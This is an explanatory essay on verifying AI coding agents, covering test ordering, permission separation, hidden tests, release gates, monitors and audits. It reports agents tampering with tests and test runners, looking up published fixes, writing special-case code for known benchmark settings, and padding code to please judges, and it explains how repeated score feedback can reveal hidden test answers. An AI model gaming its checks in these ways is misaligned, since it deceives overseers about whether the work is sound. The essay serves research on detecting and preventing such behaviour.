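If the tests are written before the code, the tester can't copy the code's mistakes into its expected answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this order in *BackendForge* for a benchmark of 56 web services. One agent drafted tests from a written specification and a list of the service's operations, and another rejected tests that these documents didn't support. A third agent built a reference program only after the resulting 7,250 tests were final.

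They then added 640 tests. Each new test had to fail on the current reference program, have support in the documents, and pass after the coding agent repaired the program without breaking any earlier test. Support in the documents matters because a test can look reasonable but add a requirement that isn't in them. For example, some services return an error if a user deletes a record that doesn't exist, while others report success. A test should not require either behavior unless the specification does. The reviewer rejected 113 candidate tests in this stage.

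Adding 640 tests, an increase of 9%, cut GPT-5.5's successes from 31 of the 56 services to 16, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 33 to 10. A service had to pass every test, so more tests could only lower the totals, but these drops are large for such a small increase. They also show that tests written early can miss mistakes, because the test writer hasn't yet seen which ones the code makes. Guo and colleagues measured the effect of better tests, not of separation, because they had no version in which one agent wrote both the tests and the code.

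*CodeMidas* (2026) reverses the order. An agent runs existing code to obtain the expected answers, reviews each assertion against the task description, and then fixes the tests. This works well when the existing code is reliable, but in the payment example the agent could record the double charge as correct.

Fixed tests can also be wrong. The coder therefore needs some way to dispute a test, and somebody else needs permission to correct it.

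### Who may change the checks

A coder that can't edit the tests can't delete or weaken them. CodeMeepo only partly enforces this separation. Its software limits which tools each agent has, but the validator needs an editing tool to write its report, and it is kept from editing anything else only by an instruction. Habibi and colleagues scored the finished programs with a clean copy of the tests, so tampering couldn't have directly raised the published scores.

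*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that forbidding something in a prompt doesn't create isolation, and recommends testing each restriction. The payment team could try to edit a test from the coder's account and confirm that the system refuses. It should also confirm that the account allowed to edit tests can edit them but can't change the refund code.

Locked tests don't stop a coder from looking up the answer. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) studied this while training a coding model on public bug reports. The team had removed later changes from each project's history, because these could reveal the real fix, and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

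In this hardened environment, 60% of training runs passed. Runs that tampered with tests passed 47% of the time, and those that tampered with the program running the tests passed 41% of the time. These lower rates don't prove that the hardening defeated tampering, since a model may tamper mostly when it is already stuck. But the 4.3% of runs that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time, so at least one shortcut was still associated with high scores.

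Stricter isolation also limits what a coder can do, since without internet access it can't read current documentation or install a missing package. But when *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* tested agents with internet access, some downloaded material from the benchmark's public repository.

### Who sees the checks

Hiding the tests makes it harder for a coder to special-case them, but it also removes useful information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) notes that visible tests from earlier requests help an agent avoid breaking old features and reveal the names and conventions that the next request assumes. A good coder could fail a hidden test just because it chose a different function name. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the coder a full list of operations and formats.

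Hidden tests can leak through feedback. Habibi and colleagues warn that an error message may contain an expected value, which the validator could repeat in its diagnosis. In Ma and colleagues' library experiment, the tests became a target even though the agents saw only test names and results.

Even less feedback can be enough to pass a hidden test if the coder gets it repeatedly. Suppose the test has 20 customers, and the program must charge or refuse each one correctly. The coder's program contains a table of guesses, and 10 are right. On each attempt, the coder changes a different guess, learns only whether the score rose, and undoes the change if it didn't. After 20 attempts, every answer is right, but the program has no rule for a new customer. The coder can do this without reading the test, as long as its code can tell the customers apart.

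If the coder learned only whether all 20 answers were right, it might need about a million attempts (2²⁰) to find them by trial and error. Vaguer feedback is therefore safer, but it also helps an honest coder less.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a general limit on score inflation for searches that learn only whether each new version scored higher. The limit grows with the square root of *k*/*N*, where *k* is the number of comparisons and *N* is the number of test cases. Doubling the comparisons therefore requires doubling the test cases to keep the same limit.

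Guo and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Pro check its work against their final tests while it was still coding. The feedback showed only whether the service had passed and, if not, whether it had failed while being built, started or tested. The model's successes rose from 2 to 7 of the 56 services. The feedback was too vague to allow much guessing about the tests, so the improvement may well be real. But the same tests supplied both the feedback and the score, so only new tests could confirm it.

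A held-out test is much more informative if its result never goes back to the coder. Gallego had three models speed up programs for graphics chips, using repeated feedback from known settings, then ran each final program once on a setting withheld from the models. Of 53 improvements on the known settings, 16 failed to carry over. Claude Opus 4.7 made one program eight times as fast by writing a special code path for the known settings, but the program ran slower than the original on the new setting. Two of the 16 failures occurred because the hardware left no room for improvement on the new setting.

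The held-out check stopped working when the task description accidentally revealed the new setting. In four cases, models wrote special code for that setting and passed. They no longer did so when Gallego removed the information and repeated the tasks.

The payment team could use one hidden set of tests to guide repairs and save another for the release decision. If the fix fails the second set and the coder learns why, the team needs fresh tests for the next decision. Writing them takes a lot of work, especially for rare conditions such as two identical orders, where there may be few different cases to write.

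### Who decides on release

A coder that decides when its own work is finished can stop too early. CodeMeepo ignores an agent's claim to have finished and applies fixed rules to the recorded results. But agents write some of those records, so a mistaken report can still lead to a wrong decision. The rules also let the pipeline set aside tests it still fails after several attempts. It keeps these tests on record and retries them once, but a run without the optional final stage can end successfully while some of them still fail.

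Giving the decision to a separate verifier can block good work. All 15 of Sion and April's programs were correct, but the verifier's tests would have blocked 14. Many of these blocks came from a bug in the experiment's software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. One builder noticed the problem, reported it and left its code unchanged. With the bug fixed, the tests would still have blocked 8 programs.

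Even a very low error rate can have this effect if one failed test can block a release. Only 0.7% of the verifier's tests were truly wrong, but at that rate a suite of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test, assuming independent errors.

Sion and April want a person to see which tests the builder disputes and why, not just a verdict. They propose that the person approve a list of required evidence before coding starts, because this list grows with the number of requirements, not the amount of code. Their experiment didn't include such lists, so nobody knows yet whether they would improve decisions. It also couldn't measure how often the verifier would stop a faulty program, because the builder never wrote one.

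### Monitoring how a coder got its result

The Qwen Team added a monitor to training to catch the shortcuts that hardening missed. The monitor read each run's commands, network requests and edits, and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour such as looking up the original fix. Another agent regularly examined samples of recent runs, and the team added any recurring new shortcut to the monitor's list.

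The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of tasks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, nothing flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a team watching only that figure would have rejected the monitor. The comparison isolates the effect of monitoring better than CodeMeepo's isolates the effect of separation, but the monitor also decided which passes counted as clean. A pass that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as clean, and training could teach the model to prefer such shortcuts. A stronger test would have people, or a monitor not used in training, review a random sample of the clean passes.

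### Random audits and final outcomes

The Qwen Team's reviewing agent concentrated on runs that had passed or triggered the monitor. This is a good way to find new shortcuts, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample. If 10% of the payment team's releases contain a shortcut and the owners closely examine 20 at random, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If 1% do, the chance is 18%.

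An audit can also discourage shortcuts if its result affects the coder's reward, but the penalty may have to be large. Suppose an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and each pass receives a reward of 1. If the owners audit 5% of passes and always recognise a shortcut, the coder gains by cheating unless each caught shortcut receives −13 or lower instead of 1. With a penalty that large, any false accusation would be very damaging in training. An audit cannot deter a coder whose weights and prompt stay the same, though the owners still learn what happened.

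The owners could also measure the final outcome, such as how many customers the shop charges twice and how many honest orders it refuses. This catches mistakes that nobody wrote a test for, but usually after they have done some harm. If one order in 1,000 is a genuine repeat, the shop needs about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The shop could limit the harm by first releasing the fix to a small share of customers.

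When the Qwen Team rewarded a website-building model using judges that looked at code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that operated each page in a browser didn't have this effect and led to better results on test tasks. But it checked only the actions that another model had planned, so a page could pass and still fail for a customer who did something else.

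Users' reactions are closer to the goal but hard to interpret. The Qwen Team studied users' messages to a coding assistant after the opening request and found that 76.6% contained no clear verdict on its work, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. These users were engineers in a continuing conversation, but a customer whose second ticket order fails may just leave. The shop therefore has to count refused orders as well as complaints.

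### Checkers also have metrics

Adding a validator, monitor or auditor creates another role whose work somebody has to judge. If the payment team scores its validator on how quickly the coder's work passes, the validator can raise its score by revealing more of the hidden tests in each diagnosis. If the team scores its monitor on the number of shortcuts it finds, the monitor may flag legitimate searches of the documentation as shortcuts.

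Incentive independence rules out rewarding a verifier for every release, but leaves open what to reward instead. Rewarding a verifier for each fault it finds would encourage false rejections, as it does for reviewers.

The owners could test a checker on a mixture of planted faults and sound changes, and count how many faults it misses and how many sound changes it rejects. This works only while the checker can't tell the planted cases from ordinary work. The owners would also have to keep changing the cases. If all the planted faults involve double charges, a checker could score perfectly without ever looking for a refused second order.
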